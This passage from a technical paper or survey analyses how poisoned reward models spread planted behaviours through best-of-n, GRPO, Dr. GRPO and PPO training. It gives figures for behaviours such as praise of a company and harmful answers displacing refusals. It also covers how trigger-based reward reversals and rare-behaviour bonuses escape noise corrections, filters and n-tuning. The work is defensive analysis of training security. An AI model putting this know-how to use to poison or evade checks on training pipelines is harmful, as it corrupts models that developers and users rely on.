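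| Attack | Reward model's preference | After fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, refugees, positive | 95.4% | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
| Anthropic, Planned Parenthood, negative | 91.9% | 2.4% | 10.9% | 43.2% | 75.2% |
| Anthropic, Coca-Cola, negative | 71.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Anthropic, Pfizer, negative | 77.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
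| Reddit, Shell, positive | 88.0% | 31.1% | 84.6% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Reddit, refugees, positive | 91.7% | 8.1% | 25.0% | 29.9% | 33.9% |
| Reddit, Coca-Cola, positive | 94.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Reddit, Shell, negative | 91.6% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

Even the most successful attacks spread more slowly than the ideal formula predicts. Positive mentions of refugees should have risen from 3.1% to 63% in one round, but they reached 20%. Responses with the planted behaviour evidently did not always score highest, or the model did not copy the highest-scoring responses perfectly. On the Reddit data, some attacks levelled off well below 100%, perhaps because the bonus was large enough to give these responses the top score only on certain prompts.

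Negative mentions had two disadvantages on the Anthropic data. They were rarer after fine-tuning, appearing in 0.3% to 2.4% of replies, compared with 3.1% to 13.9% for positive ones. A clean reward model also scored the planted negative replies above the original preferred replies only 14% of the time, compared with 31% for the positive ones, so the poisoning had to reverse the clean model's ranking more often. The loop sometimes spread the name faster than the sentiment; by the third round of the negative attack on Planned Parenthood, 99.8% of replies mentioned the organisation but only 75.2% did so negatively. These figures are somewhat uncertain, since the automatic sentiment classifier agreed with human labels on only 80% of the replies that Baumgärtner and colleagues checked for negative attacks on this dataset.

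They report that an attack needed a reward model that preferred the planted replies at least 82.8% of the time. But the negative Coca-Cola attack passed the 10% mark with a preference of 71.4%. Three of the six failed attacks were above the threshold, so a strong preference did not guarantee success. Under the normal-distribution model, any positive bonus makes a behaviour more common, and a preference of 82.8% would make a rare behaviour about eight times as common in a single round. The threshold therefore describes these runs better than it describes best-of-n in general.

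The preference figures also mean different things on the two datasets. A clean reward model already scored the planted replies above the Reddit originals 65% of the time. Another language model wrote the planted replies, so part of their high score may come from its writing style. The policy would not gain that part just by mentioning Coca-Cola.

The other threshold they report is the 5.3% sampling frequency mentioned earlier, and every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned model showed the behaviour more often than that. Baumgärtner and colleagues define this frequency once as the share of all samples and once as the share of top-ranked replies. If it refers to the best of 32, a behaviour that appears in only 0.17% of individual samples could produce the 5.3% frequency, and an attacker who poisons only the reward model might need a far less common behaviour than the paper suggests. Under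 either definition, attacks can succeed from a lower frequency, since all four successful negative attacks on the Anthropic data started below 2.5%.

To test the effect of corrupting only the language model, Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to select from the poisoned model's samples. It selected few target replies after fine-tuning or the first round, although the poisoned reward model selected many from the same samples. Once most samples showed the behaviour, the clean reward model selected replies with it too. Replacing a corrupt reward model after several rounds may therefore be too late. If 99% of samples show the behaviour, all 32 candidates show it for 72% of prompts, and no reward model can select a reply without it for those prompts. The researchers did not train on the clean reward model's selections, so it is unclear from this experiment whether further clean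 rounds would have removed the behaviour.

### Softer selection

A developer can make the selection less decisive. In soft best-of-n, which Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, the system picks response i at random with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{r_j/\beta}}.$$

Soft best-of-n becomes ordinary best-of-n as β approaches zero, and approaches the exponentially tilted policy with the same β as n grows. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilted policy from the soft best-of-n policy is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. With this bound, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.01 takes about 140 samples at β = 0.5 and about 550,000 at β = 0.1.

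For a poisoned reward model, a poor approximation to the tilted policy is safer than a good one. With a base rate of one in a thousand, a bonus of 1 and other scores tied, soft selection from 32 samples gives these results:

| β | Soft best-of-32 | Exact tilted policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 3.1% | 96% |

At β = 0.5, softening protects the developer more than the limit on n does. At β = 0.1, softening has almost no effect, and the limit on n provides nearly all the protection. In general, softening helps against a rare behaviour only if the bonus is less than about β ln n.

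Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, found that softer selection reduces the harm from reward errors, especially when the reward model is poor. A developer might conclude that an accurate reward model needs no softening, but a poisoned reward model can be accurate on almost every response. Their theory uses a better measure of error for this purpose. In the notation used here it is

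$$\beta\,\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{(r^*-\hat r)^2/\beta}\right],$$

where r* is the true reward and r̂ the learned one. For a large β this is close to the average squared error, and for a small β it approaches the largest squared error. In the example from the table, the average squared error is 0.001 at every β, but this measure rises from 0.003 at β = 0.5 to 0.03 at β = 0.2 and 0.31 at β = 0.1. To calculate it, however, a developer needs true rewards for the rare responses that carry the error.

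Khalaf and colleagues propose another variant, Best-of-Poisson, which picks the highest-scoring response but draws a random number of samples. The number is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. If the scores are first converted to percentile ranks, the result is extremely close to a tilted policy, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 higher for the same average rank. It gives almost no protection against a planted behaviour that always wins, which appears with probability

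$$1-(1-p)\,e^{-\mu p}.$$

With an average of 32 samples and a base rate of one in a thousand, this comes to 3.1%, almost the same as for a fixed n of 32.

### Would tuning n reveal the poison?

As n increases, the quality of the selected answers often rises and then falls, a pattern that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calls common in best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune method looks for the turning point, the hacking threshold described earlier. The developer collects responses scored by both the reward model and a trusted measure of quality, and HedgeTune calculates the n with the highest average quality.

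A rare planted behaviour can survive this procedure even if the quality measure is perfect. Suppose a response at the 70th percentile of the reward model's scores has a true quality of 0.7, and so on, except that the target behaviour occupies the top share p and is worthless. The average quality of the selected response is then

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,(1-p)^{n+1},$$

which is highest when n is about 1/√p. For a base rate of one in a thousand, the best choice is n = 31, and the target behaviour then appears in 3.1% of outputs, about 31 times its base rate. Going from 16 samples to 31 raises average quality from 0.925 to 0.938 but almost doubles the number of poisoned outputs. The developer has done exactly what the method recommends and has still amplified the poison.

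A more harmful behaviour lowers the best n, but not enough to eliminate the behaviour. If each poisoned output counts as −10 instead of 0, the best n is 9, and the behaviour still appears in 0.9% of outputs. If the quality measure does not penalize the behaviour at all, as might happen with praise for a company, average quality keeps rising with n and gives no reason to limit n.

Sampling error makes detection harder. If a behaviour occurs in one response in a thousand, there is a 61% chance that none of 500 scored responses shows it. The developer would then see quality rise with every increase in n and might choose the largest n the budget allows. At n = 1,000, the behaviour would appear in 63% of outputs.

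Khalaf and colleagues tested their methods on much more frequent errors. In one experiment, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the reward model wrong about the top-scoring ones. When the error affected the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around n = 50. With 50 samples, ordinary best-of-n has a 92% chance of picking a response from the top 5%, so the problem is bound to show up in average quality. For an error in the top 0.1%, the chance is only 5%. In another experiment, they trained small reward models on preference labels with 25% random noise, which does not concentrate errors on one behaviour either.

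They also state a theorem that, for any bounded measure of quality, average true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. A simple example contradicts it. Suppose quality follows the percentile rank up to the 99th percentile, and responses above that are worthless except for the top 0.01%, which are perfect. Average quality is then 0.49 at n = 1, 0.81 at n = 9, 0.06 at n = 500 and 0.95 at n = 30,000. A developer who has found one turning point therefore cannot assume it is the only one.

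### Coverage

The best n also depends on how often the model produces good answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this with a coverage coefficient,

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where π* is a good policy that the developer would like to match. If π* always gives one particular answer and the reference policy gives it 5% of the time, C is 20. Let ε² be the average squared error of the reward model on the reference policy's responses, and let R be the highest possible reward. For large enough n, the true reward that best-of-n loses relative to π* is at most, up to a constant factor,

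$$\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Increasing n lowers the risk of never sampling a good answer but raises the risk of selecting a response because the reward model overrates it. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot avoid this growing risk in the worst case. Their proof uses responses that are improbable under the reference policy and receive undeservedly high scores, as a rare planted behaviour would.

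The bound overestimates the loss from very rare poison. With a base rate of one in a thousand and a bonus of 1, the average squared error ε² is 0.001. At n = 32, the part of the bound that grows with n is 0.18, leaving out the constant, but if each poisoned output lowers true reward by one point, the actual loss is only 0.03. At n = 1,000 the two figures are much closer, at 1 and 0.63. For a given average squared error, an attacker does the most damage with a behaviour whose base rate is roughly 1/n.

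Best-of-n is therefore safest when good answers are much more common than the target behaviour. If the model gives a good answer 5% of the time, a set of 60 samples has a 95% chance of containing at least one, but only a 6% chance of containing a target behaviour that occurs in one in a thousand samples. If good answers are as rare as poisoned ones, any n large enough to make a good answer likely also makes a poisoned one likely.

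Huang and colleagues propose an alternative to best-of-n that separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. It randomly accepts or rejects samples to approximate the best policy under a chi-squared penalty, similar to the one Laidlaw and colleagues recommend for training. If ordinary responses score 0 and β is larger than pΔ, a bonus of Δ multiplies the behaviour's frequency by 1 + (1−p)Δ/β. With Δ = 1, β = 0.1 and a base rate p of one in a thousand, the behaviour appears in about 1.1% of outputs, even with unlimited samples. The increase is still proportional to the bonus, so the protection depends on limiting the scores.

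They compared the two methods on grade-school mathematics problems with an ordinary, unpoisoned reward model. As n increased, best-of-n at first solved more problems and then fewer, although the reward model's scores kept rising. The alternative showed no such decline. Its best value of β depends on the coverage and the reward model's error, which developers rarely know. But for any fixed β, the guaranteed limit on the loss does not grow with n.

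## Does scoring responses against their group filter or magnify the corruption?

GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt, as best-of-n selection does, but it trains on all of them instead of only the winner. In a group of G responses, each one's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation s. A planted bonus on one response changes the mean and s, so it also changes the other responses' advantages. This normalization can enlarge, shrink or remove the bonus before it reaches the policy, depending on the other responses' rewards.

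### How the rest of the group changes a bonus

If every response in a group gets the same bonus, the mean rises by that amount, the standard deviation s stays the same, and the bonus cancels out. So if a reward model scores all answers to triggered prompts five points too high, the error has no effect on the policy's training. For the same reason, a bonus for the target behaviour stops reinforcing it once every response in the group shows it.

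The bonus also provides no signal in a group with no target response. If one response in a thousand is a target response, 99.2% of groups of eight contain none. When all eight responses in such a group score the same, as often happens with right-or-wrong rewards, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the gradient.

Now suppose all eight responses in a group would tie, but one gets a bonus Δ. The bonus raises the mean by Δ/8 and makes the standard deviation Δ√7/8. Each response's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so Δ cancels. In general, the favoured response in a group of G gets an advantage of √(G−1) and each of the others gets −1/√(G−1). For a group of eight, these are 2.65 and −0.38, whether the bonus is 0.01 or 100. Most software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this matters only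 for far smaller bonuses.

Clean scores within a group usually differ, and when they do, the size of the bonus affects the advantage. The table gives the advantage of a response whose clean score is average for its group of eight, after the reward model adds a bonus to its score.

| Bonus | Clean scores tied | Clean standard deviation 0.1 | Clean standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.65 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
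| 0.1 | 2.65 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 2.65 | 2.53 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.65 | 2.64 | 2.53 |

Normalization thus caps the effect of large errors and inflates that of tiny ones. When the clean scores in a group are tied, a bonus of 0.01 has as much effect as a bonus of 10 can have in any group, and it can have the same effect when the clean scores are merely close together.

In the earlier refusal example, refusals scored 0.8, useless replies scored −1, and the rare harmful answers scored 1 because of the poison. When a group contains one harmful answer and seven refusals, the harmful answer gets an advantage of 2.65, although it scores only 0.2 points higher than the refusals. If a useless reply replaces one of the refusals, the harmful answer's advantage falls to 0.66. Averaged over groups of eight, a harmful answer's advantage is about seven times that of a refusal, compared with about twice without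 dividing by the group's standard deviation. Refusals are so common that their logit still grows more than 100 times as fast as that of harmful answers at first, but it would grow more than 400 times as fast without the division, so normalization weakens the protection the model gets from refusing reliably.

Larger groups raise the cap, to 3.9 for 16 responses and 7.9 for 64. With unlimited samples, if the only rewarded response had a probability of one in a thousand, its normalized advantage would be 31.6, so small groups understate how unusual it is. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, prove a general version of this for right-or-wrong rewards. Among groups that produce any update, a rewarded response's estimated advantage is on average lower than its true advantage if such responses make up less than 1/G of the policy's output. This holds whether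 or not the advantage is divided by s. They consider the shortfall a defect because the model learns too little from its rare correct answers, and they correct it by giving hard prompts more weight. If the reward is poisoned, the shortfall gives some protection against rare target behaviour, and the correction could remove that protection.

### Why a small bonus can overcome the KL penalty

GRPO usually applies the KL penalty as a separate term, which it does not divide by s, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For any one prompt, dividing the rewards by s is therefore equivalent to keeping the rewards and multiplying β by s. If s is 0.1, a β of 0.5 restrains the policy only as much as a β of 0.05 would without the division. If s is 4, the same β restrains it as much as a β of 2 would.

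In a group that ties apart from the bonus, s is proportional to the bonus, so a smaller bonus also means a weaker effective penalty. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, give a formula for right-or-wrong rewards that describes how the share of rewarded responses changes from one round of optimization to the next. Leaving out a small constant, the share stops changing at a value q that satisfies

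$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\right),$$

where p is the share under the reference policy. The same equation describes a planted bonus when clean scores tie, and Δ does not appear in it. In the ordinary KL optimum, the exponent would be Δ/β.

That formula assumes exact means and standard deviations, as if groups were very large. In groups of eight, the cap makes the effect milder, and a bonus of any size acts on average like an unnormalized bonus of 1.9 to 2.6 points, depending on how common the behaviour already is. The next table shows where the target behaviour settles from a base rate of one in a thousand if clean scores tie, training is long and clipping has no effect.

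| β | KL optimum, bonus 0.01 | KL optimum, bonus 1 | GRPO, groups of eight, any bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 13% | almost 100% |

Normalization also shortens the wait before a rare behaviour spreads. Without normalization, the wait is roughly 1/(pΔ), which at this base rate is about 100,000 units of training time for a bonus of 0.01. The wait is about 380 units with normalization, whatever the size of the bonus. But normalization doesn't help the policy find extremely rare outputs in the first place.

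Reward-model scores rarely tie exactly, so these figures are an upper limit on what a tiny bonus can do. Near-ties are more realistic, and they are likely when a model gives almost the same short refusal eight times, or late in training, when the spread of rewards tends to shrink.

### Tests with small accidental differences

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the same problem in terms of noise. If a score is the sum of a true value and an unrelated error, s reflects the spread of both. On a prompt whose answers are equally good, nearly all of s comes from the error, and dividing by s enlarges the error until the prompt counts as much as one with real differences in quality. Changing the learning rate can't correct this, because it changes every prompt's weight by the same factor.

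They tested the effect by training Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on 10,000 user prompts, using a learned reward model to score eight responses to each. Leaving out the division raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its win rate on creative-writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. With those rewards, the responses in a group either tie exactly or contain a real difference, so there are no small errors to enlarge. The comparison supports the explanation, but the reward model's errors were accidental, and they did not measure whether any particular behaviour spread.

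Prolonged GRPO training on small score differences can damage an image generator's output. In *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the image model FLUX.1-dev produced eight images per prompt, and a reward model gave them very similar scores. When the reward model was HPSv2, scores kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated from about step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually turned unnaturally dark. Wang, Li and colleagues call the cause an illusory advantage, noting that the gradient is proportional to 1/s and that the failure came sooner with HPSv2, whose scores varied less within each group. Training on HPSv2 also lowered FLUX.1-dev's score for following prompts from 61.3 to 58.8. However, three automatic measures of image quality not used in training rose slightly, so the evidence of visual damage comes mainly from the sample images.

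They then kept UnifiedReward but replaced each image's score with the share of the other seven images that it beat. This greatly reduced the drift towards dark images. They attribute the improvement to win rates varying more than the original scores, but that cannot be the whole reason, because dividing by s cancels any uniform change of scale. Win rates also change the spacing between scores. Without ties, the top image in a group of eight always gets an advantage of 1.53, however far ahead it is, whereas a lone outlier could get 2.65 from raw scores. With a planted bonus, win rates would lower the maximum advantage but would still inflate tiny differences. A bonus of 0.01 that moved a response from the middle of a close group to the top would still give it the full 1.53.

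In the most drastic example, Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school mathematics with one point for a correct answer and a deduction of up to 0.3 for length. When all five answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, so GRPO gives the shortest one a large positive advantage. Before training, the model solved about 71.5% of the test problems. After 40 steps, it solved 8% on average over four runs, and its answers had shrunk to between 3 and 18 tokens. A deduction of at most 0.1 was just as damaging, with accuracy falling to 5.5% in a single run, as one would expect if normalization cancels the size of the deduction in groups where every answer is wrong.

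Yu also tested a filter based on the one in *DAPO*, which discards groups whose responses all succeed or all fail. When the filter used correctness, the model solved 75.4% of the problems. When it used the combined score, it kept groups of wrong answers because their lengths differed, and accuracy fell to 4%. A filter that used a poisoned reward model's scores would have the same weakness. It would keep a group in which the bonus is the only difference and discard a similar group in which no response has the bonus. For a request such as "write a polite email", there may be no independent test of correctness to use instead.

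Normalization can enlarge a flaw without ruining the model. When Yu rewarded the longest wrong answer instead of the shortest, accuracy did not collapse, probably because a longer response can still contain the solution. The attacker's praise for a company would also leave the solution intact, so accuracy could stay high while the praise spread, and a developer who watched only accuracy would miss it.

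### Dropping the division

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues proposed it in 2025 to correct a bias that made responses longer, especially wrong ones. In Yu's experiment, it prevented the collapse without any filter. The model solved 71.8% of the problems after training, about as many as before. A 7B model trained on harder problems fell to zero with GRPO but reached 67.5% with Dr. GRPO. Both Dr. GRPO results come from single runs.

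If the rewards of five wrong answers range from −0.30 to −0.05, dividing by their standard deviation, s, gives advantages of up to about 1.4. Without the division, the largest is about 0.12, while groups that mix right and wrong answers produce advantages of about 0.7. The length deduction still pushes the policy towards short wrong answers, but the push from correct answers is about six times as strong.

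A small planted bonus would shrink in the same way. In a tied group of eight, Dr. GRPO gives a bonus of 0.01 an advantage of 0.009, compared with 2.65 under GRPO. But Dr. GRPO also removes the cap, so a bonus of 100 gets an advantage of 87.5. PPO-style clipping limits the change in each update, but it doesn't shrink the advantage relative to other prompts' advantages. An attacker facing Dr. GRPO therefore has a reason to make the reward model as confident as possible, whereas under GRPO extra confidence barely raises the advantage once the bonus is several times the clean spread. Trigger attacks can produce such large bonuses, so switching to Dr. GRPO is not a general defence.

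Dr. GRPO has a second weakness when developers add several rewards together. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. The reward that varies most therefore has the most influence. Dr. GRPO drops the division by s, but this doesn't change the result, because the division rescales every reward's contribution within a group by the same factor.

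In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was trained to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Text that wasn't Chinese could score well on readability. Before training, 14.7% of the outputs were not in Chinese. The share rose to 68.7% with GRPO and 70.7% with Dr. GRPO. Training amplified an accidental reward error, and the loophole was easy to find because the model already produced non-Chinese text fairly often. A penalty for non-Chinese text lowered both figures to 1.2%, but the developer had to know about the loophole to write that penalty.

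The theorem also suggests that a planted bonus would gain influence as the behaviour it rewards spreads. Suppose ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a bonus of 1 applies to one response in a thousand. The bonus then has a standard deviation of only 0.03 and a correlation of about 0.03 with the advantage. Once half of the responses show the behaviour, the correlation is 0.45. A developer who checked early in training which features of a response went with a high advantage would probably overlook the rewarded behaviour.

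Ichihara and colleagues propose normalizing each reward separately before adding them, which lowered the share of non-Chinese translations to 5.6%. This works well when the flawed reward is the one that varies most. If the poisoned reward varies little, separate normalization could magnify the corruption. Suppose the poisoned reward gives one of eight responses a bonus of 0.01 and scores them all equally otherwise, while a second, clean reward has a standard deviation of 1. The bonus contributes about 0.009 to that response's advantage if the rewards are added before normalizing, but 2.65 if they are normalized separately.

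### What a large error does to the clean signal

Normalization caps the advantage of a response with a huge bonus, but it does so by increasing s, which also shrinks the differences among the clean responses. If the clean scores in a group of eight have a standard deviation of 1 and an otherwise average response gets a bonus of 10, the gap in advantage between any two other responses shrinks to 29% of its original size. The update then mostly trains the policy to prefer the poisoned response, and does little to teach it which of the others is best.

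In *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove that these differences vanish as the error grows. They also measured the effect on 5,000 saved groups of 16 responses, scored by a learned reward model. Shifting one reward in each group by four times the standard deviation of all the scores in the dataset left 14.5% of the original contrast among the clean responses, and shifting it by 16 times left 3.6%.

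Scores for the same prompt typically had a standard deviation about seven times smaller than that of the whole dataset, so even the smaller shift, four standard deviations overall, was about 28 within a group. By the same algebra, a shift of one overall standard deviation would remove about half of the contrast. A bonus that looks unremarkable on a plot of all reward scores can therefore dominate the comparison between responses to a single prompt.

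Replacing the group mean with an average that ignores outliers did not help, because the outlier still enlarged s. Li, Tian and colleagues had to limit how much any single reward could contribute to both the advantage and s, which preserved 52% of the clean contrast at the largest shift. But with the settings they report, the shifted response would still have an advantage above 3, compared with 3.9 under ordinary normalization. Their method protects what the policy learns about clean responses, but it would remove little of the attacker's influence. They did not train a policy on the shifted rewards.

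A lone poisoned response does limited harm to clean learning while the behaviour is rare, because few groups contain it. As the behaviour spreads, it affects more groups, and clean quality may stop improving while the target behaviour becomes more common. But with a moderate bonus of 1 and a clean standard deviation of 1, the contrast shrinks by only about 5%, so a developer might notice no loss of quality.

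### Random flips and targeted errors

Resistance to noisy rewards is sometimes a reason to expect resistance to poisoning, but the mathematics of the two differ. El Mansouri and colleagues analyse a checker that accepts wrong answers at a rate ρ⁺ and rejects correct ones at a rate ρ⁻, independently of anything else in the answer. For Dr. GRPO, the expected gradient from the reward is then the clean gradient multiplied by

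$$1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

Random errors weaken the push towards correct answers without changing its direction, as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, as when the checker's verdict is a fair coin flip, the expected gradient is zero. In GRPO, noise also changes s, which rescales the gradient further but leaves its direction the same.

El Mansouri and colleagues trained two small models with Dr. GRPO on grade-school mathematics and flipped the rewards at random.

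| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Gradient remaining | Accuracy, Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 48.4% | 35.0% |

Accuracy fell at every step, but the errors in the first row, a considerable amount of noise, lowered it by only five or six percentage points. Other tests found smaller losses. In Yu's experiment with a filter on correctness, flipping 15% of the outcomes left accuracy at 75.6%, about the same as with no flips. When Wang, Li and colleagues flipped 10% of their image comparisons, the score for following prompts fell from 69.5 to 67.9, still well above the untrained model's 61.3. But noise can reduce accuracy more on harder problems. On the MATH benchmark, accepting 30% of wrong answers and rejecting 40% of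 correct ones cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 52.2% to 24.9%.

If an attacker reverses every judgement on prompts that contain a trigger, both error rates on those prompts are 100%, the factor is −1, and the policy learns the opposite of what it should at full speed. Normalization doesn't weaken this, because reversing right-or-wrong rewards leaves s unchanged. If triggered prompts make up 1% of the data, the overall error rates are only 1% each. Random errors at that rate would give a factor of 0.98, so someone checking only the overall rates would see almost no sign of the reversal.

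An ordinary error rate can also conceal an attack that has no trigger. El Mansouri and colleagues found that one learned reward model for mathematics accepted only 2% of wrong answers. In principle, a behaviour that occurs in one response in a thousand could account for a small part of that 2% and still earn a reward every time. Unlike random mistakes, these rewards would all push the policy in the same direction.

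Their proposed correction for noise may do little against deliberate poisoning. It estimates the two error rates, ρ⁺ and ρ⁻, from labelled answers and uses them to adjust the rewards. With one learned reward model, it raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. In Dr. GRPO, however, subtracting the group mean reduces the correction to dividing every advantage by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. This restores the strength of the clean signal but also strengthens a planted reward by the same factor. Estimating separate error rates for different kinds of prompts might help against a trigger, but only if the developer had labelled answers to prompts containing it.

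### Are rule-based rewards a defence?

Sanderson and colleagues argue that GRPO is robust because it is used with rule-based rewards. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, likewise say that poisoning the reward model "is not applicable" to GRPO, which mostly relies on rewards that a program can verify. Tampering with preference labels cannot change a program that checks whether an answer equals 42. But this protection comes from the program rather than the group comparison, and PPO would have it too if it used the same reward.

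Developers also run GRPO on scores from learned reward models. Li, Zhang and colleagues did this for general user requests, and El Mansouri and colleagues for mathematics and code, where a rule was available. Open-ended writing has no rule to replace the reward model. Anyone who uses GRPO with a model of human preferences is exposed to tampering with those preferences in the same way as someone who uses PPO.

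A rule also does not prevent every other kind of poisoning. Blagoev and colleagues studied training in which several participants generate responses, share them, and each update their own copy of the model, with a rule checking the format and the final answer. In most experiments, a quarter of the participants were malicious. They shared responses that passed the check but also contained unwanted material, and over five runs of each attack, the honest participants' models learned to reproduce it. In one mathematics experiment, nearly all of the honest models' answers contained the planted text within about 40 updates. In a coding experiment, somewhat more than half showed the unwanted behaviour.

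The attack works because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a response is correct and others in its group are wrong, training reinforces any unwanted material in it along with the solution. The reward has no planted bonus, and the rule judges the final answer correctly. The attacker instead supplies the behaviour inside successful responses, so the honest models don't have to find it by sampling. Someone who can only alter preference labels can't do this, so the experiment is evidence against trusting rule-based rewards in general but only weak evidence of how far poisoned preferences spread. Blagoev and colleagues could block most of the attacks by screening shared responses, but not one that only made correct answers longer.

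Poisoned preferences can enter a mostly rule-based system most directly through a combined reward. Suppose a developer gives one point for a correct answer and adds a learned style score multiplied by 0.1. If the style reward model has a planted bonus of 1, the bonus adds 0.1 to the total reward. In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, it raises a correct answer's advantage by about 0.2 over the other correct ones. But if all eight answers are correct, their style scores otherwise tie, and only one answer triggers the bonus, that answer receives the full advantage of 2.65. Such all-correct groups become more common as the model improves at the task. Unless the developer discards them or stops dividing by the group's standard deviation, what the policy learns from them depends on the small learned component.

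## Which of the three routes passes on more corruption at equal optimization pressure?

PPO, GRPO and best-of-n have no common setting to hold fixed. PPO and GRPO have a β and a number of steps, while best-of-n has only n. Researchers therefore compare them on a shared measure, such as the KL divergence from the reference policy, the gain in the reward model's score, or the number of sampled responses. The choice of measure can change which route ranks as passing on the most corruption.

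### The same KL can buy 3% or 46%

Suppose a reward model always gives its highest scores to a behaviour with a base rate of one in a thousand. Best-of-32 raises the behaviour to about 3% of outputs, at a KL of about 2.5 nats. A policy with the same KL that changed only the frequency of this behaviour could produce it in 46% of outputs, the maximum for any policy at that KL.

The difference arises because best-of-32 also favours ordinary responses with higher rewards. Raising the behaviour from 0.1% to 3.2% accounts for only 0.08 of the 2.5 nats. If all the ordinary responses tied, the total KL would be 0.08 nats, and an exponentially tilted policy with that KL would show the behaviour exactly as often as best-of-32. The usual formula for the KL of best-of-n would still give 2.5 nats, since it is only an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues showed. A developer who used this formula to set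 a KL limit for PPO could allow far more poisoned outputs than best-of-32 produces.

When ordinary responses differ in score, the tilted policy also uses part of its KL to favour the higher-scoring ones. The next table assumes normally distributed scores, with the bonus in standard deviations and a KL of 2.5 for both policies.

| Bonus | Best-of-32 | Tilted policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55% | 0.9% |
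| 2 | 1.5% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 19% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 34% |

The gap widens because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, whereas tilting also uses their size. If the developer converted the scores to percentile ranks before tilting, the behaviour would appear in about 3.2% of outputs at this KL, about the same rate as with best-of-32. This fits with what Khalaf and colleagues found, that a version of best-of-n nearly matches the tilted optimum on ranked scores.

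Matching the policies by proxy reward, the score from the corrupted reward model, narrows the gap. When the bonus is five standard deviations, best-of-32 raises the average score by about 2.2. A tilted policy that raises the score by the same amount shows the behaviour in 21% of outputs, at a KL of only 1.6.

The order can reverse if optimization pressure is measured by the number of samples. In the earlier estimate for PPO with clipping, 2,000 samples raise a one-token behaviour from 0.1% to only about 0.14%. The behaviour reaches 3.2% after about 5,800 samples, then roughly 50% after fewer than 200 more. Best-of-32 produces the behaviour in 3.2% of outputs from the first request, but it needs 32 samples for every answer.

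### Where GRPO fits in

GRPO changes how the KL is distributed among prompts, because it divides rewards by each group's standard deviation. Suppose the scores on half of the prompts have a standard deviation of 1 and there is no bonus. On the other half, all responses get the same score except those with the target behaviour, which again has a base rate of one in a thousand. The table shows how often the behaviour appears on the second half when the average KL over all prompts is about 1. With unlimited samples, PPO would approach the KL optimum.

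| Bonus | KL optimum | Best-of-19 | GRPO, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 10% |
| 10 | 35% | 1.9% | 10% |

The ranking at equal KL depends on how strongly the reward model favours the behaviour. GRPO passes on the most corruption when the bonus is tiny, while the KL optimum passes on almost none, but the KL optimum passes on the most when the bonus is large. These figures assume exact ties and enough training for GRPO to settle, so they show what can happen, not what a typical run would do.

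### Best-of-n against PPO in practice

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-n with PPO on language models. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

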